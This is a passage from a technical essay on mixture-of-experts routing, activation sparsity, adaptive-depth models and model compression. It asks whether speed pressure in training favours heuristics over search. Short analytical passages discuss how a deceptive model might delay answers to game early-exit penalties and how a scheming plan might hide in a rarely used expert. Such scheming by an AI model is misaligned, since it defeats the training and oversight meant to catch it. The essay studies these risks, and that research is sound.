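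LongCat-Flash doesn't use the same amount of compute on every pass, so an average speed prior could apply to it in something like its original sense. The experts in a layer run in parallel, though, so using fewer of them reduces the total work but not the serial depth.

Meituan found that without an explicit constraint, LongCat-Flash tended to use its idle experts too little, even though using them more would have reduced computation. This is direct evidence against the idea that training on ordinary text favors less computation for its own sake.

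The company therefore sets a target of eight working experts per token on average. A controller adds a bias to each working expert's score before the router selects the top 12. After each training step, it changes the bias in proportion to

(8/12) × (1/512) − (the expert's share of all selections).

At the target, the router sends 8/512, or about 1.6 per cent, of tokens to each working expert. If an expert receives 2 per cent, its bias falls, and some of its least suitable tokens go to other experts, including idle ones. The bias affects only which experts are selected, not the weight of their outputs in the sum. The bias is separate from the prediction loss, although Meituan also includes the idle experts in a balancing term that enters the loss. After about 20 billion tokens of adjustment, the average number of working experts per token stayed within 1 per cent of eight, while the standard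 deviation across tokens grew to about three.

The controller also raises the average when it is too low, so a network can't reduce its total computation by finding quicker methods. If it uses fewer experts on one token, it can use more on another. Using an expert on one token therefore leaves less computation for other tokens, just as, on the capacity reading, using weights for one purpose leaves less capacity for others.

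Meituan tested whether varying the number of active parameters per token helps by comparing two smaller models with the same average computation. One used 6 billion parameters on every token, and the other used between 4.2 and 7.0 billion. The second model had a consistently lower loss.

### Which tokens receive more

In LongCat-Flash's first layer, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, numbers and punctuation receive fewer working experts. The pattern is weaker in the last layer, though in a Chinese example the tokens just before punctuation tended to receive fewer working experts. Meituan suggests that the amount of computation depends on the token itself in early layers, and on how hard the next token is to predict in late layers.

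Across benchmarks, English text received more working experts on average than Chinese or mathematical text. If the extra experts mainly served search or multi-step reasoning, mathematics would probably receive the most. But averages over tokens are weak evidence, because mathematical text contains many numbers and symbols, and the average could hide a few tokens among them that need a lot of work.

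The idea of idle experts comes from *MoE++*, in which Jin and colleagues used three kinds. One outputs zero, one copies its input, and one mixes the input with a learned vector. The model selects two experts for each token, and either can be working or idle. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the verb "touch" used an average of 1.77 working experts per layer, most nouns used between 1.5 and 1.7, and word fragments such as "pper" usually used fewer than 1.5. Jin and colleagues conclude that the number of working experts depends on the content and complexity of individual tokens, not on the overall difficulty of the task.

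They also measured how much time the experts took. A setting called τ determines how strongly the balancing penalty discourages idle experts. These are the results for their smallest model, with eight working experts and four idle ones per layer. The second column follows from their formula for the intended allocation:

| Model | Working experts per token (target) | Time spent in experts | Average score on nine benchmarks |
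|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 535 ms | 44.3 |
| τ = 1 | 1.33 | 450 ms | 44.5 |
| τ = 0.75 | 1.2 | 428 ms | 45.6 |
| τ = 0.5 | 1 | 387 ms | 44.9 |
| τ = 0.25 | 0.67 | 278 ms | 44.9 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.33 | 202 ms | 43.4 |

Using fewer active experts saves time here, and a moderate reduction doesn't seem to hurt performance. The averages make the strongest reduction look better than it is, because the score on one set of yes-or-no questions happened to rise from 50.9 to 57.6. Without that benchmark, the model with τ = 0.1 scores 1.8 points below the standard one on average.

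### Larger successors

LongCat-2.0, which Meituan released in June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses an average of about 48 billion per token, according to its model card, *LongCat-2.0*. Yang Liang (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that it keeps the zero-computation experts and that the number of active parameters varies from 33 to 56 billion. The maximum is about 1.7 times the minimum, as in LongCat-Flash. Even the simplest token uses 33 billion parameters, although the article describes simple tokens as using no computing power. LongCat-2.5 followed in November 2026 with the same total and average active parameter counts, according to TMTPost's *美团LongCat-2.5开源*.

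Other designs also vary the computation per token. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) describes threshold routing, in which an expert runs if its score passes a threshold, so the number of active experts can vary between tokens. The survey of mixture-of-experts architectures describes a design with experts of different sizes, in which two tokens can use the same number of experts but different amounts of computation.

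### Neurons that training leaves inactive

Developers build expert sparsity into a network, but sparse activity can also develop during training. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied T5, an older Google language model whose neurons use the ReLU function. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so with random starting weights about half the neurons are active on any token. After training, an average of 2.7 per cent were active in the base model, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a feed-forward block. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 12 per cent between layers.

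In the first layer of a trained T5, every neuron was active on at least some of roughly 410,000 tokens, so the sparsity wasn't caused by neurons that had stopped working. About 93.5 per cent of the neurons were active on less than a tenth of the tokens. Wider networks had more active neurons, but a smaller share of their neurons were active.

Li and colleagues tested three explanations on image classifiers.

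- The labels might organise the data so well that a few neurons are enough. But when the researchers replaced every label with a random one, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer were active.
- Natural images might have a simple structure that needs few neurons. Training on images of random pixels also left fewer than 10 per cent active.
- The network might have more capacity than it needs to fit the data. With an endless supply of random images and labels, which no network can fit, the middle layers rose to between 10 and 20 per cent, still far below half.

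Each factor affected the level of activity, but none accounted for the drop from 50 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect the training process itself, and they prove that the first gradient step tends to reduce activity. Suppose a neuron with activity a adds either +a or −a to an output that should be 1, with equal chances because its outgoing weight is random. The average squared error is

((a − 1)² + (a + 1)²) / 2 = a² + 1,

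which is lowest when a is zero. A neuron whose output is random only adds noise, so training turns it down.

Early in training, the loss pushes the neuron's activity down only because its output is unhelpful. Once training has given the neuron a useful outgoing weight, reducing its activity may raise the loss. The proof therefore covers only the start of training, though the measured activity kept falling for some time before it levelled off.

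In one test, the researchers kept only the 128 most active neurons in each feed-forward block of an image classifier and set the rest to zero. Accuracy was 74.83 per cent, compared with 74.85 per cent without the limit. When 80 per cent of the training labels were wrong, the limited network reached 30.8 per cent and the ordinary one 25.4 per cent. The ordinary network began to memorise the wrong labels, while the limited one kept improving on new images. Sparse activity worked against storing answers one by one in this test, so a preference for it needn't be a preference for lookup tables.

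### What sparse activity saves

A feed-forward block multiplies by one table of weights to find out which neurons are active, and by a second to produce its output. If 2.7 per cent of the neurons are active, software can skip 97.3 per cent of the second multiplication but normally has to do all of the first, so the block takes about 51 per cent of its usual operations. When Li and colleagues ran the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on Google's chips, it produced tokens only about 10 per cent faster, because such hardware handles irregular patterns of zeros poorly.

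Most current language models have no exact zeros to skip. *Prox* (2026) describes the SwiGLU design, which Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral use. SwiGLU multiplies two values for each neuron after passing one of them through a smooth function called SiLU. ReLU turns −2 into 0, while SiLU turns −2 into −0.24 and −5 into about −0.03. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains that developers of large language models prefer smooth functions because these functions allow finer control over how strongly a neuron responds.

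*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without any penalty for activity, these models still develop "effective" sparsity, in which many values are small enough to matter little. The share of active neurons then depends on the cutoff below which researchers count a value as inactive, so a figure for a SwiGLU model isn't directly comparable with T5's 2.7 per cent.

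### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the connections themselves sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero, and they gradually kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also kept about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

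To measure the size of a mechanism, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at or below 0.15, freezing each removed part at its average value. At the same loss, the remaining mechanisms were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

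The mechanism for quotation marks has 12 nodes (mostly neurons and single positions in a vector) and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

Another mechanism determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so sparse connections don't seem to be the reason that training produced this heuristic instead of proper counting.

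Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Existing hardware is built for dense matrices, so a model with very few connections can be slow to run. Making the weights sparser in a model of fixed size made its predictions worse. Increasing the model's size while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its mechanisms smaller.

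These models can use only a limited number of connections. A mechanism takes up some of them even when it is inactive, so the limit favors mechanisms that need fewer. It also discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons, as happens in superposition. A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an identifiable role, far more than in a dense model.

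### Does sparsity favour heuristics over search?

None of the 20 coding tasks calls for search, and Li and colleagues' experiments don't identify what the active neurons compute. Idle experts come closest to a speed prior that could separate the two. Suppose a heuristic needs one working expert per layer, a search needs 12, and the heuristic fails on one token in 100. Searching on every token would exceed LongCat-Flash's average of eight. Searching only where the heuristic fails takes

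0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 12 = 1.11

experts per token and leaves almost seven for other work. In a dense network, a branch of this kind saves nothing. Here it gives training a reason to use the heuristic on easy tokens, but hardly any reason to give up the search on hard ones, where it adds only 0.12 to the average.

The controller also counts experts regardless of what they compute. A search that fits into two experts uses less of the budget than a set of heuristics spread over ten. Meituan's data on which tokens receive more experts can't show which of these cases is common.

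Sparsity could make scheming more or less likely. A plan that the model uses only after training could sit in an expert that stays inactive until then, so it would use almost none of the average budget. But load balancing makes it hard to reserve a whole expert for rare occasions. If the router sent no training tokens to that expert, the controller would keep raising its bias until it received about 1.6 per cent of them, and training on those tokens would change its weights. The plan could still share an expert that does ordinary work, but its survival would then depend on competition for weights, as in a dense network.

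Comparisons between architectures give better evidence about stored knowledge and reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that mixtures of experts match dense models of the same total size on tasks that depend on memory, but do worse on reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation reasoned more accurately, while memorisation improved with total parameter count. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models when training repeats the same data.

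Reasoning benchmarks don't isolate search, since a model can also answer them with good heuristics. Still, Nakamura and colleagues showed that two networks can predict text equally well but differ in how well they reason, and that the amount of active computation affects which of these networks training produces. In that sense, a small budget of active experts favours stored knowledge even between networks with the same loss. Developers set that budget before training by choosing k. With a fixed k, training can't lower the budget further, and LongCat-Flash needed a controller to keep its average number of active experts down to eight.

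## Ouro, PonderNet and early-exit models: what happens when depth has a price

LongCat-Flash varies how many experts a token uses, but every token still goes through all 28 layers. Other networks vary the number of layers or repeated passes, so their developers can penalise slow computation directly. Paul Colognese, the alignment researcher who favoured an average speed prior over a maximum one, proposed such a penalty in 2022 to discourage deception.

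He described three practical methods:

- Train a small network first, and move to a slightly larger one only if it performs badly. Colognese thought this hopelessly uncompetitive, because every new size needs a new training run.
- Let a network run several times on the same task, using its earlier output as a scratchpad. Training starts with few passes and adds more until performance is good enough. This limits the maximum. To limit the average, developers could penalise extra passes or train a second model to predict how many each task needs.
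- Attach outputs to the intermediate layers and change the loss so that the network gains by answering early.

Colognese also noticed that a model that is already deceptive could exploit early exits by delaying its answer to gain time, for example by working out everything about a task except one key detail. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose, because a penalty that is too small has no effect, and with one that is too large the network may not use the computation that the task requires.

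### PonderNet's halting probability

DeepMind researchers had already built a network much like Colognese's second proposal. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, apply the same block of computation repeatedly. After each step n, the network gives a prediction and a halting probability λₙ, which is the chance that it stops now if it hasn't stopped before. The overall chance of stopping at step n is

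pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

Training minimises

Σ pₙLₙ + β × KL(p, prior)

where Lₙ is the prediction loss at step n. The KL divergence measures how far the halting probabilities are from a chosen prior, and β sets how much that distance matters. PonderNet uses a geometric prior, in which each step is less likely than the previous one by a constant factor.

Suppose a network can take at most three steps, with losses of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. If λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 0.5, it stops at step 1 with probability 0.2, at step 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at step 3 with the remaining 0.4. The expected loss is

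0.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40.

A geometric prior that halves at each step, cut off after three, gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The KL divergence is then

0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 4/7) + 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 2/7) + 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 1/7) ≈ 0.34.

| Where the network stops | Expected loss | KL divergence | Total with β = 0.01 | Total with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always step 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.006 | 1.56 |
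| Always step 2 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.413 | 1.65 |
| Always step 3 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 0.119 | 2.05 |
| The mixture above | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.403 | 0.74 |

With β = 0.01, the value in the PonderNet experiments, always taking three steps is best. Each further step adds 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, to the penalty, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the loss by more than that. With β = 1, the mixture is best, because the penalty also applies to a network that always stops at the same step.

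Banino and colleagues don't explicitly minimise the number of steps, which they think isn't necessarily a good objective. Their penalty discourages the network from running longer than the prior suggests, but also encourages it to try different stopping points.

PonderNet tested its method on parity, where the network has to decide whether a list contains an odd number of ones. With a prior that averaged ten steps, the network learned to use about three. One likely reason is that occasional early stops give early predictions some weight in the loss, so training improves them. With a prior that averaged just over one step, the network couldn't solve the task. On lists longer than those in training, another version increased its steps to about five and remained almost perfectly accurate.

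### Why Ouro's developers avoided a price on depth

Ouro is a family of language models that reuse their layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller version has 24 layers and the larger one has 48, and a token can go through the whole stack up to four times. After each loop, an exit gate computes a halting probability from the token's vector. The token stops at the first loop where the cumulative probability reaches a threshold. If the probabilities of stopping at the four loops are 0.10, 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, the token stops after loop 2 with a threshold of 0.5 and after loop 3 with a threshold of 0.8.

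The training objective is

Σ pₜLₜ − β × H(p)

where H is the entropy of the exit probabilities. Entropy is highest when all four loops are equally likely, so this amounts to PonderNet's objective with a uniform prior. A token that always stops after loop 1 and one that always stops after loop 4 both incur a penalty of β × ln 4, or about 0.07 at the β of 0.05 that applied for most of training. The penalty makes it expensive to commit to one loop, but it doesn't make depth expensive.

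Zhu and colleagues chose the uniform prior deliberately. They call it "depth-unbiased" and say it separates decisions based on difficulty from "any global compute preference". They needed a penalty because, without one, the gate moves all its probability to the last loop. Later loops usually predict a little better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which shifts even more probability towards them. This is some of the clearest evidence against a default preference for speed, since a network that could stop early learned to run every loop.

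Zhu and colleagues also compared the uniform prior with geometric priors in a 776-million-parameter model. The uniform prior gave a lower training loss, and the gap grew as the geometric prior put more weight on early exits. If the curves show the loss averaged over exits, part of this gap is inevitable, because a geometric prior gives more weight to the less accurate early loops. But they report that the uniform prior also gave better accuracy for the same average number of loops.

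Loops carry a real penalty only in a later stage of training. The gate learns to continue if another loop would lower a token's loss by more than about 0.005, and to stop otherwise. The rest of the model is frozen during this stage, so the penalty can change when the model stops but not what it has learned to compute. It therefore can't select honest computation over scheming. The penalty also doesn't prevent the delay that Colognese described, since a model whose predictions improve late gets more loops, and nothing in this stage trains it to improve sooner.

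In the first stage, delay raises the expected loss. In the three-step example, holding back until step 3 would raise the loss at step 2 from 0.4 to 1.0, and the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.64. Training would therefore discourage delay unless the model could somehow interfere with its own updates.

### Stored knowledge and reasoning

A penalty on depth would reduce some abilities more than others. Zhu and colleagues measured stored knowledge by training small models on invented biographies of up to 500,000 people. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times, so looping didn't help them memorise more.

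Arithmetic gave a very different result. The models had to evaluate nested expressions with 24 operations, modulo 23, without writing out any steps. A two-layer network reached 7.5 per cent accuracy when it ran once and 78.0 per cent when it looped six times. A network with 12 separate layers, which uses as much computation as the looped one and has more parameters, reached 34.8 per cent. Repeating layers seems to make a repetitive procedure easier to learn. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) similarly found that extra loops improved performance on basic reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as extra layers did. But on a set of six general benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues' models with separate layers outperformed looped ones of the same depth.

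The full-size Ouro models show a similar but less tidy pattern. These are accuracies after each loop on five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 per cent, and on olympiad problems that a version of Ouro 1.4B solves by reasoning in writing:

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 36.0% | 37.0% | 36.0% | 39.0% |
| Virology | 44.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
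| School government and politics | 39.4% | 72.0% | 82.4% | 79.8% |
| Formal logic | 23.8% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 57.9% |
| Elementary mathematics | 31.0% | 61.9% | 74.6% | 79.1% |
| Olympiad problems | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that loops mainly help a model combine stored knowledge. The results on global facts and elementary mathematics fit this well, but accuracy doubled on government and politics, which is largely a factual subject. That gain may arise because the first loop is bad at turning stored knowledge into an answer.

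Reducing depth also hurts long written answers for a reason unrelated to reasoning. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a 24-layer model that had to produce every token from layer 12. Its perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178, and its text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens, because each bad token became part of the input for the next. This accumulation of errors could partly explain the low score on olympiad problems after one loop. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem and still show a large gain in mathematics.

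Running Ouro for more loops than it was trained with doesn't help much and can lower accuracy. The reasoning version of Ouro 2.6B scored 76.4 per cent on the olympiad problems with four loops, the number used in training, and 39.3 per cent with eight.

### Whether hard tokens receive more loops

Zhu and colleagues intended Ouro to stop early on easy tokens and continue on hard ones. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that this mostly doesn't happen. Tokens stopped after loop 2 or loop 3, depending on the threshold, and almost none stopped after loop 1. Most tokens stopped at the same loop as the token before them, so the model behaved much like one with a fixed, smaller number of loops.

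Mishra and colleagues blame the penalty, which applies to each token separately. Suppose four tokens each stop with certainty, one at each loop. Each token incurs the full penalty of β × ln 4, even though the four loops are used equally often overall. Applying the penalty to the average of the tokens' stopping distributions would reduce it to zero. When they trained 160-million-parameter models this way, tokens stopped at widely different loops. In the few samples they inspected, the tokens that stopped early were easy ones, such as commas and spaces.

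The penalty could also change where the computation happened. With β at 0.1 from the start of training, the small models did all their work in the first loop and passed the result through the other loops almost unchanged. A penalty of this kind can therefore make a network shallow in practice, even though every loop is still available. The researchers avoided this by introducing the penalty gradually.

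Ouro's early exits didn't save computation during text generation either. If one token stops after loop 2 and a later token reaches loop 3, attention needs data from the earlier token's third loop, so the released code runs all four loops for every token. Mishra and colleagues let the later token use data from the earlier token's last completed loop. This cut computation and memory by up to 30 per cent with about the same performance.

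### Rewarding early answers in a small network

The Ouro experiments do not show whether the trouble comes from rewarding early answers or from the gate. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated the two in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* by giving the loss at each loop a fixed weight instead of using a gate. They trained four-layer networks with up to six loops on arithmetic modulo 23, with at most ten operations. One version weighted all six loops equally. The other gave 30 per cent of the weight to the first loop, 21 per cent to the second, progressively less to the third, fourth and fifth, and the remaining 17 per cent to the sixth.

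| Weights in the loss | Loops for 95% accuracy | Loops for 98% accuracy | Loops for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.5 | 6.0 | not reached |
| More on early loops | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

These are averages over three runs in which every expression received the same number of loops. Weighting the early loops more heavily produced correct answers earlier without reducing accuracy. When the networks could stop once they were confident, the second version reached 95 per cent accuracy after an average of 1.4 loops. It took more loops to become confident on harder expressions.

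Networks that learned a gate at the same time did worse. In one example with the same preference for early loops, the gated network reached 76 per cent accuracy after all six loops, while the network with fixed weights reached 100 per cent. Popescu and colleagues then froze trained networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on networks trained with fixed weights but didn't improve the ones that had learned with a gate. The gated networks therefore did worse because of what they had learned to compute, not because of how they decided when to stop.

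This may explain why geometric priors hurt in the Ouro experiment, where the model also learned a gate. Another possible reason is that language is a much broader task than modular arithmetic, so a language model may have more use for its later loops.

Popescu and colleagues found that simple rules for Ouro, such as stopping when the vector hardly changes between loops, often did about as well as the trained gate. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the gate made Ouro 1.4B between 1.24 and 1.58 times as fast. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mishra and colleagues, because the model can choose among given answers without generating a long text whose tokens stop at different loops.

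### Early exits in a standard transformer

Developers can reward early answers in models that don't loop their layers. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) first looked at how an ordinary model, the original Llama 7B, completed a coding prompt. On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers. The model needed all 32 to predict the "for" that starts a loop in the code, even though that prediction looks easy. For another token, it predicted "range" by layer 7, changed its prediction between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

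Since ordinary training doesn't reward early answers, their method encourages them in two ways. It skips layers at random during training, later ones more often, so the network can't depend as much on the later layers. It also applies the prediction loss after intermediate layers, with larger weights for later ones. At the strongest setting, a four-layer network would have weights of 0, 10, 30 and 60 per cent.

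Suppose one such network has a loss of 0.1 from layer 2 onwards, and another has a loss of 3 until layer 4 lowers it to 0.1. Ordinary training gives both a loss of 0.1. With the weights above, the first still has a loss of 0.1, but the second has

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.26.

The loss now pushes the model to answer early, which can conflict with the final prediction. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying the extra loss to every layer throughout training slowed learning and made the last layer less accurate, so they introduced it gradually or applied it to different layers in turn. When the model generates text, the early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them together. This made generation up to 2.16 times as fast on a summarisation task.

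*FlexEE* (2026) reports that similar training greatly improved the predictions from the middle layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and left the last layer's performance nearly unchanged. The improvement may come partly from making existing results readable rather than from computing them earlier. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), the usual output step applied after block 15 of Mistral 7B agreed with the full model only 5.5 per cent of the time. A separately trained output step raised this to 30.2 per cent without changing the network itself.

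Without such a reward, recent models seem to offer fewer chances to exit early than older ones. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) calculated how much computation a model could skip if the closeness of each layer's prediction to the final one were known in advance. When they allowed accuracy to fall by about five percentage points, Llama 2 7B could skip 2.1 per cent of its layers on school maths problems, while Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.04 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception at 4.5 per cent.

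Wei and colleagues also found that further pretraining and fine-tuning tend to make a model less suitable for early exits. Like the ordinary logit lens, their method probably underestimates how much the middle layers have computed. But the result agrees with the studies of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, which found no evidence that default training moves answers into earlier layers.

### Goals and search

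None of these experiments tests whether penalising depth changes a network's goals or makes it rely on heuristics instead of search. They measure accuracy, speed and the layer or loop at which an answer appears. When Popescu and colleagues' networks reached the right answer in fewer loops, they may have learned a shortcut or fitted the same procedure into fewer steps, and we can't tell which from their accuracy. Ouro's gains from looping don't show that it searches, either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that loops let a model search among the facts it has stored. They prove that an idealised looped network can trace the connections in a graph, as a transformer of logarithmic depth can. But the proof relies on full attention and a special threshold function, and it doesn't show that Ouro learned anything similar.

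The closest evidence on safety suggests that more computation can make a model safer. Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 330 harmful requests and found that its responses became less harmful with more loops, even beyond the four used in training. Its internal vectors also separated harmful from harmless prompts more clearly. These results concern how well a model recognises harmful requests, not whether it has hidden aims, but they mean that penalising depth could weaken a safeguard that needs several loops.

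A test of Colognese's proposal would have to apply the depth penalty while the network is still learning what to compute, as PonderNet and LayerSkip do, and not only to a gate on a finished model. It would also have to look for scheming that runs alongside the task in the first loop, which a penalty on further loops doesn't affect.

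## Pruned, quantised and distilled models: what is lost when computation is cut

Developers can get a model that is cheaper to run by removing some of a finished network's layers or weights, storing its numbers less precisely, or training a smaller network to imitate it. Engineers call these methods compression, and developers use them to apply speed pressure in practice, so they don't have to rely on training to find quick computations.

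The commercial incentive to cut computation is strong. Roodman (2026, *The plunging price of thought*) estimates for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate follows the cheapest way of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The price of DNA sequencing fell only about a quarter as fast. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). The rate varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites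 a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of competition problems and 3.23-fold on another.

### Choosing a cheap model and training a cheap computation

These prices are for different models. A developer can run o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna on the same exam and keep the one that costs less. Gradient descent, by contrast, only adjusts the weights within one architecture, which doesn't change the number of operations in a fixed-compute network. Prices also depend on chips, profit margins and the length of written reasoning, none of which affects what happens inside a pass. The market therefore selects strongly for cheap models, but falling prices are no evidence that training favours computations that need fewer operations within a model.

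Developers can still determine which computations survive by choosing between versions of a model, and their choice depends largely on what they test. Suppose a company has versions with 80, 60 and 40 layers, which score 69, 68 and 67 per cent on a knowledge test but 55, 30 and 5 per cent on a mathematics test. If the company tests only knowledge, it will probably sell the 40-layer version, giving up mathematics without having decided to. These numbers are invented, but real models behave similarly.

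### What each method cuts

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Removing 40 of 80 layers roughly halves the longest chain of dependent steps, so it bears directly on the serial-depth reading. It also removes half the weights in the layers, which reduces capacity somewhat. Removing individual weights also reduces capacity but hardly shortens the chain. A neuron that adds up 1,000 products in pairs needs ten rounds of addition, and it still needs ten if a quarter of the products are removed.

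Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual rule for N bits as

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where the maximum is the largest weight in a group. If that is 200, the possible values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. A weight of 30 becomes 25 at 4 bits and about 29.7 at 8 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 35 at 4 bits. Each token still goes through the same layers in the same order, so the saving comes from cheaper storage and arithmetic, and the serial depth stays the same.

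Distillation trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of an existing network, the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but a teacher can give a probability for every possible next token. The student's loss is then often the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own. A smaller student has fewer weights and often fewer layers. Unlike a pruned or rounded network, the student learns afresh, by gradient descent, how to use its limited capacity.

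### How many layers can go

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with between 32 and 80 layers. To decide which n layers to remove, they compared the residual stream x before a block of n layers with the stream y after it, using the angular distance

d = (1/π) × arccos(x·y / (|x||y|)).

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers removed the block with the smallest distance and connected the layers on either side. They then trained the model a little further, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, to repair the mismatch.

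On MMLU, accuracy stayed nearly flat as layers disappeared and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at these points:

| Models | Share of layers removed before accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Llama 2 70B could lose about 40 of its 80 layers and still answer most of the questions it had answered before. The removable blocks were mostly deep ones, which fits the finding that late layers often change the residual stream little. A cruder method, removing the deepest layers except the last, worked about as well after the repair.

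By contrast, Llama 2 70B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. So did its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. Long answers alone don't explain this, because the model's MMLU score held up about as well when it reasoned in writing before answering as it did on the ordinary version. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are important for storing knowledge and deeper ones for more complicated computation.

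The loss on ordinary text also rose with every increase in pruning. In the repaired models, this rise was slow and steady, with no jump where the MMLU score collapsed. The layers that weren't needed for MMLU were therefore still lowering the loss.

Later tests confirm the gap but not the division between shallow and deep layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing early or middle layers from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores on multiple-choice mathematics, while HellaSwag scores were sensitive to a narrower range of layers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models. Mathematics and coding scores fell sharply when particular layers were removed, but the positions of those layers differed between models. Summarisation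 scores fell much less.

### Retraining a pruned model

Shrestha and colleagues also tested how much of the lost performance further training can restore. They removed a quarter of the layers and trained the pruned models on answers the original models had written. With the better of their training sets, Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4 per cent on tasks where it had to write out a solution.

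To make recovery as easy as possible, they then retrained all the weights on the original models' solutions to school mathematics problems. Pruning had reduced Llama's GSM8K score from 79.3 to 0.9 per cent, and retraining raised it to 51.5 at best. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 89.4 to 2.1 per cent and recovered to 65.2. Mistral 7B originally scored 46.1 per cent and recovered only to 11.3. These experiments used modest amounts of data, and the researchers don't conclude that full recovery is impossible.

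Minitron, a public model, had far more retraining. Its developers removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and distilled the original into the remaining layers, using about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues, it solved 23.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems, about half as many as the unpruned model in that comparison. But 94 billion tokens is less than one per cent of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta trained the original, so the pruned network had little training in which to learn to do mathematics with half the layers.

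*UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, measured how much of its knowledge and reasoning scores Llama 3.1 8B kept:

| Method | What it cuts | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
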